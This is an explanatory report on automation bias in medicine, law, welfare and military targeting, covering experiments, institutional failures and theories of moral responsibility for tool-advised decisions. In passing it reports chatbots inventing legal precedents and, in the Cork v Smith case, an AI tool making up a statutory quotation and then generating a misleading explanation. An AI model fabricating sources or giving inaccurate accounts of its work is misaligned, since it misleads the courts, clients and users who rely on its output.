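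Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional references and consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to the recommendations as the model produced them. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three doctors then graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. They assessed the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

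| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores. The adjusted gap comes from a statistical model that also accounts for other influences on the scores. With only 22 physicians in each group, random assignment can easily leave one group a little stronger than the other. Adjustment made both gaps larger, so the group with the planted errors probably had a slight advantage that hid part of the effect.

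Both measures also understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the group given some wrong advice received sound advice in half its cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, an average gap of 14 points means a gap of about 28 points on the three with errors. But as in Dratsch's experiment, this gap compares good advice with bad. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether these physicians would have done better without the chatbot.

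It also had no untrained group. Sánchez rightly concludes that training did not prevent the effect but may still have reduced it. An employer cannot assume that such a course protects doctors from bad advice, but this is not evidence that the course is useless. In a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, researchers tested whether a behavioural nudge helps (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

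### When people resist or pick and choose

The best evidence against routine deference comes from a trial in two hospitals. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomised 2,069 patients in western China to see a specialist as usual or to talk to a chatbot first, alone or with help from staff. The chatbot took a history and wrote the specialist a report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report, and consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot alone.

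If the specialists had been copying the chatbot, their notes on these patients should have differed from their notes on the rest. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in the recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They took this as compelling evidence that the specialists were not directly adopting the chatbot's assessments.

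The trial is good evidence that the chatbot didn't change ordinary practice much, but the researchers did not plant errors or single out cases where the chatbot was wrong. The chatbot's reports contradicted the specialists' notes in only 2.8% to 5.7% of the cases compared. In most of the others the two agreed, and in the rest the specialist had written nothing on the point. When a report matched a specialist's own view, her note would be the same whether she copied the report or ignored it. If a few specialists accepted a few bad diagnoses, a comparison of all the notes would probably not reveal it.

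Other experiments suggest that people may defer to human advice about as much as to automated advice. Gaube and colleagues, whose work Sánchez also covers, gave physicians the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that Dutch participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than an equivalent one from a human expert. If so, part of what researchers call automation bias is a general willingness to take advice, which would remain if a human consultant replaced the software.

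Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for what they call selective adherence, or following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it in an experiment with 904 people, for both human and algorithmic advice. They did not find it among 1,345 civil servants studied soon after a Dutch scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, and they suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to the problem. An average acceptance rate does not reveal selective adherence. An official who questions half of a tool's warnings appears to be actively checking it, even if she mainly questions warnings about people like herself.

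People also reject advice that is right. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, after experiments in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoided an algorithm once they had seen it make mistakes, even when it outperformed humans. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about three-quarters of studies on the topic find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. The bail judges who did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it may be an example.

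Aversion and automation bias can coexist because they arise in different conditions. In the studies of aversion, people learn that the algorithm has made a mistake and then decide whether to use it again. A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion on her screen usually isn't told that it is wrong. Beck and colleagues gave half of their workers three wrong figures at the start, and this made no meaningful difference to how they treated the rest, probably because many of them never noticed the errors.

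Experts may catch more of a tool's errors because they recognise them, or only because they disagree with the tool more often. Experiments that report only how people handle wrong advice can't distinguish these explanations. The senior residents in the breast-imaging simulation seem to have recognised the errors, because they scored about 90% whether the estimate was sound or misleading.

### From the laboratory to practice

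Wrong suggestions made up 30% of Dratsch's 40 test cases and half of the cases in the breast-imaging simulation. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time. Few organisations would buy a tool that was wrong this often, but researchers plant this many errors because testing with a realistic error rate would require thousands of cases.

The total harm depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong. Among Dratsch's very experienced readers, accuracy was about 37 points lower with a wrong suggestion than with a right one. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, their average accuracy falls by about 11 points. If 5% are wrong, it falls by less than two, assuming readers accept wrong suggestions equally often in both situations. But they may accept them more often when errors are rare, because frequent errors can make people suspicious and a tool that has been right for weeks gives them little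 reason to check it. The experiments may therefore overstate the total harm while understating how readily people accept an occasional error.

The simulated cases may also overstate or understate how often people defer at work. Participants may have been less vigilant because their mistakes couldn't harm a patient. But they also had no other patients waiting and no fear of a lawsuit for overriding the tool, which may have made them less likely to defer. With six written cases, as in Qazi's trial, different planted errors could have noticeably changed the gap.

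Figures from practice are scarce. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms (heart tracings) in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The acceptance rate was much lower than in the mammography experiment, perhaps because a doctor can check a tracing in a few seconds. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of medical studies in which wrong advice from decision-support tools made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely.

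## What has happened when institutions relied on automated analysis?

In most of the experiments, one person saw one piece of advice and made one decision. In an institution, many people may handle a wrong output before it harms anyone, and they may have targets to meet, too little time, or no way to find out where it came from. The cases below involve an accounting system, a fraud-risk model, a forecast of medical need, chatbots and a military targeting platform.

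### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon, which contained no AI, was Fujitsu's accounting system for the branches of the UK Post Office, which began installing it in 1999. It recorded each transaction and calculated how much money a branch should hold, but faults sometimes made it show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office treated these shortfalls as real. It demanded repayment from subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, and prosecuted hundreds of them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), Horizon evidence reportedly led to more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. Some of those convicted went to prison, and others paid fines or lost property.

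Many subpostmasters, who used Horizon every day, disputed its figures. Investigators, prosecutors and courts deferred to it, though most of them had never worked with it. English law encouraged this deference. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party using a computer-generated document in a criminal trial to prove that the computer was working properly. Since its repeal took effect, courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published by Bentham's Gaze, the Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform, had said that this presumption would work fairly.

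A presumption determines which side has to prove a point. Green (2023) argues in *Computer says guilty* that a presumption starts to cause miscarriages of justice when the other side has no realistic way to rebut it. A subpostmaster had the branch's own records, but the Post Office and Fujitsu had the error logs and the bug reports from other branches. To get these, a defendant had to know what to ask for and then rely on the prosecutor to hand it over.

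The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the wrongful convictions mainly to prosecutors' deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and notes that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters either, because a Post Office witness who believed Horizon was reliable could have vouched for it. But that witness would have had to give reasons, which the defence could have tested.

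In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence on changing the presumption. It worried that prosecutions would slow down if the Crown had to prove that every device worked, so it asked whether the law should treat text messages differently from figures calculated by software. Reform seems to have stalled. In September 2026, the page for its *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) still listed the call as closed, with no outcome.

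For about 20 years, subpostmasters took the blame for Horizon's errors. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting their claims in court before a High Court judge accepted in December 2019 that software errors could have caused shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing convictions. Action against individuals has been slower. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reported in June 2026 that a former general counsel faced disciplinary proceedings for failing to give oral evidence to the public inquiry, a failure that came after the main events of the scandal. A police investigation was still under way.

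### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance from the tax authority for part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly. Without that information, an official cannot check the score. She can only investigate the family, and the high score has already given her a reason to suspect them.

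The investigations were ruinous because officials punished small mistakes severely. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the whole year's allowance, and the authority demanded repayments, often of tens of thousands of euros. Many families went deep into debt. The model had not flagged all of them, since fraud investigators also pursued parents as a group if their childcare agency was under suspicion. A fairer model would have spared some families an investigation, but the others would still have lost the whole year's allowance over a small error.

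Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments, so proving that a mistake was trivial did not help. A parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Responsibility therefore fell mostly on institutions, and taxpayers paid for the compensation and the fine.

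### nH Predict and the end of nursing care

UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the federal insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million earlier ones to project how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The projection is an estimate, and the dispute is about whether staff treated it as a limit.

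In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the nH Predict algorithm to cut off care that patients' doctors considered necessary. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of insurers in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

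The newsletter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. An employee with that target would have good reason to follow the projection even if she agreed with the patient's doctor. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. A spokesperson for Optum, its health-services arm, told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that nH Predict is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

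The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that they won about 90% of those appeals. Posts about the lawsuit often call the second figure a "90% error rate", but it is weak evidence of the tool's accuracy, partly because patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, there would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to almost 100%.

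Medicare Advantage insurers seem to deny a lot of nursing care that they cannot defend on appeal, with or without nH Predict. Across the industry, they denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed roughly one denial in ten. About 95% of appeals over stays in skilled-nursing facilities succeeded, close to the 97% for requests that naviHealth had processed.

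No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In September 2025 the judge refused UnitedHealth's request to divide the exchange of evidence into stages. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents, granting six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of request in full or in part, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents include records of whether the company designed the tool to override doctors, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In May the court moved the deadlines for expert evidence and for deciding whether the families can sue on behalf of other members. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a new defence to the claim that members had overpaid for their plans, as *Plaintiffs' Response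 to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows.

### Invented citations in court

Chatbots sometimes invent legal precedents, with plausible names and references. A lawyer can usually check in a few minutes whether a case exists, and courts have been strict with those who don't. In the leading English ruling, *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two sets of false citations together. In one, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to ensure that they do. It referred the lawyers to their regulators.

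In August 2024 the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai cited six judgments when it opened insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's bank loans. According to the Supreme Court of India's judgment in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), three of the six did not exist and the other three did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal had quoted. The bank said that its lawyers had not supplied the citations and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. An appeal tribunal repeated all six in September 2025, when it dismissed a challenge by one of Essel's directors.

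The Supreme Court set both decisions aside on 2 July 2026. It held that a decision resting on invented precedents is no decision in law, whether or not the inventions affected the result. The court applied this strict rule even though the result may well have been right, since the appeal tribunal had also relied on a clause in the guarantee itself. The Supreme Court took no view on the merits. The bank and the company went back to where they had been almost two years earlier and, if the bank's account is correct, neither was at fault.

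The appeal tribunal probably assumed that somebody had already checked the cases, and a second reader who assumes this adds little. The Supreme Court describes a similar failure in an English case from 2026, *Cork v Smith*. A junior lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons accepted a statutory quotation that the firm's AI tool had made up, and the supervising partners did not notice. When the judge asked about it, the firm sent a misleading explanation that the software had also generated. The clients had to find new lawyers, and the judge criticised the firm publicly but did not begin contempt proceedings, because there had been no deliberate dishonesty.

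Lawyers who file false citations are usually held personally responsible, but it is less clear what happens to judges who rely on them. India's Supreme Court called a judge's reliance on invented cases a serious lapse, and earlier in 2026 the same two justices had said that it might amount to misconduct, as LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing "AI-Generated Fake Judgments", Terms It Misconduct* (2026) reports. But their July judgment imposed no penalty on the tribunal's members. It directed the Bar Council of India to prepare disciplinary guidance for lawyers, although the only evidence about the source of these citations pointed to the tribunal.

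### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts differ slightly.

US forces planned the campaign with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans, and Anthropic's Claude model ranks the targets by importance. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed the site as military.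 Maven received that entry along with many others and recommended the site as a target for the first day.

Satellite images showed walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings by 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the database that targeting staff used. The original error was therefore human, and former military officials told Semafor that people were at fault rather than AI (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*).

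Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they made an omission error. Nobody has explained why they expected a warning. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract provides. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, so such a check was evidently possible, although this does not prove that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier.

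Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed proposed targets after Maven. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. Several reviews are much safer than one only if the reviewers can make different mistakes. If each of five reviewers has a 50% chance of catching an error, all five will miss it about 3% of the time when they work independently, but may miss it half the time when they all consult the same out-of-date record.

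They also had to work fast. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven reduced the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had cut the staff who assess risks to civilians by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school. Officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake, though current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the abandoned programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. The problem is older than AI. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that software which copies existing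 routines can produce these errors faster.

A United Nations fact-finding mission held the United States responsible for the strike. It concluded that US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which would make the strike a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said the forces acted on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior commander was at the site. That differs from the account involving an old database entry, and only the Pentagon's own report is likely to settle how to reconcile the two. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so public knowledge of Maven's role comes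 mostly from anonymous officials.

### Where the checks failed

| Case | What weakened the check | Who bore the harm | Who has answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Presumption that computers work; fault records withheld from defendants | Subpostmasters | The Post Office in civil court; few individuals |
| Dutch benefits | Scores without reasons; all-or-nothing repayment | Parents and children | The government, which resigned; the tax authority, through a fine |
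| nH Predict (alleged) | Staff target tied to the projection; very few appeals | Patients and their families | Nobody yet |
| Invented citations | Readers who did not look the cases up | Clients and opposing parties | Mostly individual lawyers |
| Minab | Out-of-date record; haste; reviewers with a common source | Schoolchildren and other civilians | Nobody publicly |

Of these cases, individual deference best explains the invented citations. The lawyers and judges could easily have checked them, and no rule or target stopped them. If the officials' account is right, deference also partly explains Minab, but the staff who trusted Maven had lost the time and the colleagues that might have made them doubt it. If the allegations about nH Predict are true, UnitedHealth's staff deferred because their employer measured them on whether they followed its predictions. The Dutch officials had a score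 they could not examine, and the Post Office had a commercial interest in trusting Horizon.

Most of the people who could have checked the output, except for some of the lawyers, did not suffer when it was wrong, so they had little reason to spend time checking it. Lawyers are also unusual because their opponents have both the motive and the means to expose a false citation. Subpostmasters had a motive to expose errors but could not see the fault records.

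Appeals can make up for weak checking only if people use them and the reviewer can consider what went wrong. UnitedHealth's patients seldom appealed, although those who did usually won. Dutch parents did appeal, but the courts considered themselves bound to uphold the full repayment. In Minab no appeal was possible, so the record could only be corrected before the launch.

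## Who is morally responsible for a decision a tool advised?

People approved the prosecutions of subpostmasters, the investigations of Dutch parents and the strike on Minab, but that does not by itself mean they deserve all, or even most, of the blame. Some philosophers worry that when people rely on a machine for much of a decision, nobody deserves blame for the result. Others worry that the public will blame whoever worked most closely with the machine, however little that person could have done. Both can happen in the same case, since the public may blame someone even when nobody deserves it.

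### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. If a machine keeps changing its own rules as it gains experience, even its makers may be unable to control or predict its behavior, so it would be unfair to blame them for it. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon attacked civilians, he argued, neither the programmer nor the commander would have chosen the target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. He concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons in war.

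Decision support is a harder case because a human did decide. A radiologist who signs a wrong report could have written a different one, so she had control, at least formally, but she may have lacked knowledge. The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* imagines a recruitment system that wrongly rejects a Black woman. Giving a recruiter the final decision may not close the responsibility gap. If the system recommends rejection without giving reasons, the recruiter may have no idea that she is discriminating, and it would be unfair to blame her for something she could not have known. If the system explained that it had marked the applicant down for being a Black woman, a recruiter who followed it anyway would clearly be responsible. Real explanations are seldom so explicit. One might cite a postcode, and the recruiter would have to work out that it stands in for race.

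### Decisions that express someone else's values

Most of this debate is about whom to blame when something goes wrong. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, argues that decision support also raises a question of authorship, even when nothing goes wrong. Zeiser separates accountability (who deserves blame or a penalty), answerability (who can explain and justify the decision) and attributability (whose values the decision expresses). A manager who takes the blame for an employee's decision is accountable for it, although it expresses the employee's values.

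Zeiser gives the example of Susan, a recruiter who cares about diversity and team spirit and is wary of workaholics. She uses a tool that ranks candidates, but she cannot see how it weighs experience against education. If she follows the ranking, there is an attributability gap, because values she has not endorsed have significantly influenced the outcome. The tool may have every fact right and the new employee may be excellent, but the decision is still less Susan's own. The gap would remain even if the tool's weighting matched her values, because the match would be luck.

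Medical tools contain such values too. Suppose a tool recommends withholding t-PA from stroke patients whenever the probability of a bleed is above 10%. That threshold makes sense only if giving the drug to a patient with a bleed is nine times as bad as withholding it from a patient without one. A doctor who considers it four times as bad would set the threshold at 20%. If the probability were 15%, she would give the drug against the tool's recommendation, even though she agreed with its reading of the scan.

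Zeiser suggests either showing users a tool's values so that they can endorse or reject them, or letting users adjust those values. Neither is easy if the tool recommends whatever treatment other physicians would probably have chosen, since its values are then an average of many people's. A tool could also just describe the facts, although Zeiser points out that its makers' values also influence its descriptions.

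Gaps of this kind may not always be a problem. Susan was always hiring on behalf of her company, and doctors follow national guidelines whose trade-offs they did not choose. Zeiser accepts that everyone relies on other people's judgments, treats attributability as a matter of degree, and leaves open which decisions need it. But a doctor can read a guideline and decide whether she agrees with it, which she cannot do with an opaque tool.

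### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe the opposite danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, make a similar argument about medicine. They compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Suppose a tool recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician can accept the recommendation or make her own decision, but she may not know that the tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups. Forming her own opinion first helps only if the tool then agrees with her. Under National Health Service guidance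 in England, a professional must nevertheless make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

The clinician may also blame herself. Clinicians involved in an error can become "second victims", with depression, anxiety or worse. Some recover partly by learning from what happened, but Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians can learn little from an error nobody can explain, except to stop using the tool.

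Lawton and colleagues describe a risk but do not measure how often it occurs. Experiments suggest that people do assign blame in this way. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated how responsible a driver, an automated car and its manufacturer were for an accident. They blamed drivers even for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held a supervisor more responsible when the AI worked under supervision than when it was fully autonomous, but held the other people and organisations behind the AI less responsible. Adding a human supervisor may therefore shift blame away from the companies that make and sell a system.

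In three studies with 628 participants, Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* found that people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, human or machine, rather than simply preferring to blame the human. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. If so, job descriptions could create crumple zones, because an operator told to supervise the system at all times will seem to have broken a rule after almost any accident.

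### Negligence and surrender

Whether a user deserves blame depends partly on what she did with the evidence available to her. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the bias. In weak automation bias, the user follows the tool without consulting evidence within her reach that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, she follows the tool despite having seen that evidence. A radiologist who only glances at a scan the tool left unmarked before passing it shows the weak form. If she notices a suspicious patch but dismisses it because the tool marked nothing, she shows the strong form.

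Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence, since she failed to take the care her role required. In the strong form, she surrenders her judgment by treating the tool's view as more authoritative than her own because of its source. They argue that this compromises her autonomy, because she acts against her own conclusion, and breaches a duty to exercise human judgment when the stakes are high.

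Both forms require evidence that someone with her training could realistically have used. That excludes many overworked people. Israeli analysts reportedly spent only seconds on some targets proposed by Lavender, a military decision-support system. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. On that view, whoever set the pace bears much of the responsibility.

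Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a tool can be rational when it clearly outperforms people and they cannot check it. But they reject the objection that strong automation bias is often sensible because the user trusts the tool more than herself. They argue that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds the tool's real reliability, however unsure of herself the user is. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. He knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few such people, yet he accepts its high-risk label because it has usually been right before.

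They also cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which participants decided whether to cooperate with a partner. Among those who thought their partner was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advised to by what was supposedly an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when it supposedly came from an expert, unlike in the studies where people deferred equally to AI and experts.

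The loan officer seems blameworthy because he had a specific reason to distrust the score. Without such a reason, blame is harder to justify. In the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts replaced their own assessment with a conflicting one from the AI 67 times. The change was correct in 29 cases and wrong in 38, a difference that could be due to chance. An expert looking at a single image could not have known whether the change would be correct.

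### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility offers a way to check how much a user contributed. The general version appears in Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the final action taken. Y₁ to Yₘ are the data that the automation collects, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. The result is the share of the uncertainty about the final action that the automation does not resolve. For a tool that gives a yes-or-no classification to a user who makes the final decision, the formula reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X).

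Suppose a tool says yes in half of all cases, and its user overrides a yes as often as a no. H(Z) is then one bit, and if p is the override rate, her share is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If she overrides the tool 20% of the time, her share is about 0.72. At 5% it is 0.29, and at 1% it is 0.08.

These figures do not depend on whether the overrides were any good. Suppose the tool is right in 90 cases out of 100, and its errors are evenly divided between yes and no:

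| What the user does | Cases right out of 100, on average | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides exactly the ten wrong outputs | 100 | 0.47 |
| Overrides ten outputs at random | 82 | 0.47 |
| Ignores the tool and flips a coin | 50 | 1 |
| Always does the opposite of what the tool says | 10 | 0 |

The model attributes to the human all the uncertainty that the automation leaves, so it cannot distinguish informed overrides from random ones. A user who reverses every output scores zero, although her policy caused 90 mistakes. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their theoretical predictions by assuming a rational user who departs from the tool only when her own information justifies it. Studies that apply the measure to real behaviour should also report how much the overrides changed accuracy. In the table, the expert user adds ten right answers and the random one loses eight.

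The measure is also an average over many cases, so it cannot be used to determine who is responsible in a single case. Douer and Meyer contrast it with a model designed for single events, which scores a person's responsibility as 1 / (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made the difference. For a user with the final say, N is zero, so her responsibility is 1 even if she overrides the tool only once in 100 cases. The averaged measure can put the same user's responsibility at 8%. That low score is useful to someone designing a system, but it does not excuse a particular mistake.

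The model predicts that the user's share of causal responsibility will fall below 20% once the tool is more than twice as good as she is at telling the two kinds of case apart, provided it is set to her priorities. If it is set to different priorities, she should rely on it less, even if it is better than she is. Douer and Meyer tested this with 30 students who sorted intact items from defective ones. With an aid set to the students' own priorities, they kept 43% of the causal responsibility. They kept 85% with a second aid, which was equally good at telling the items apart but was designed to let almost no defect through, so it also flagged 65% of the intact items. People can evidently rely less on a tool when its priorities differ from theirs, but these students learned after every item whether they had been right, while Susan never finds out how the candidates she rejected would have done.

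### How users and observers judge the human share

Douer and Meyer also compared the measure with people's own judgments. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an Israeli cheese factory where sensors report when a milk tank is empty and an operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty, so an alert is right 99.975% of the time. Operators thought that their memory of whether a tank was full was right about 90% of the time. At that accuracy, if an operator believes a tank is full after an alert, the chance that it is empty is still 99.8%.

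Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels, and climbing up to check an empty one costs 750 in lost production. An operator who doubts the alert therefore has an expected loss of about 11 shekels if he obeys it and about 748 if he checks. His best policy is always to obey, so his share of the causal responsibility is zero.

The researchers asked five employees about a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the person in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held that person fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed with them. Five people is a very small sample, and each had an interest in who was blamed.

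The supervisor in the story had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and the real supervisor said that the operator should have called to ask. The researchers' calculation left out this cheaper check. Calling would have been sensible if the operator had doubts, but the factory has about 144 alerts a day, and a call would save little more than one shekel on an average alert. The real supervisor's criticism is fair only if something should have made the operator suspicious.

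A laboratory study gives weaker support for the idea that onlookers are too harsh. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), one student in each of 30 pairs sorted items with an aid while the other watched. On a seven-point scale, users rated their own contribution at 4.5 with a poor aid and 2.5 with a good one, while observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. Observers did not assign significantly more responsibility overall, but they adjusted their ratings less for the quality of the aid. Their higher rating with the good aid may have been justified, since users in this study too kept far more of the causal responsibility than they would have if they had used the aid optimally.

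Researchers have also asked how far people feel that such a decision is their own. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 participants read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. From low to high involvement, average ratings on a seven-point scale fell from 5.66 to 3.88 for ownership of the decision, from 5.07 to 3.32 for control, and from 5.56 to 3.87 for human responsibility. But participants had been told how much authority the human had, so they were partly repeating what they had read. *Check the box!* suggests that feeling less responsible may contribute to automation bias. People feel less responsible for a task they share with colleagues or an automated system, and may leave more of the checking to the other party.

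### Earlier choices and the choice to rely

Some writers deny that there is a responsibility gap, arguing that people made every choice that led to the harm. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, develops this view in a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to The Brighter Side's *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, he traces human choices through five layers: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the care its operators take afterwards. At each layer, he asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm and how to divide the responsibility. On this view, a company can be responsible for a known kind of failure even if it did not predict the particular output.

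This approach draws attention to the people whom a crumple zone would protect from blame. If the allegations about nH Predict are true, for example, managers chose to require staff to stay within 1% of its projections. That was a deployment decision, and its likely effect on patients was easy to foresee.

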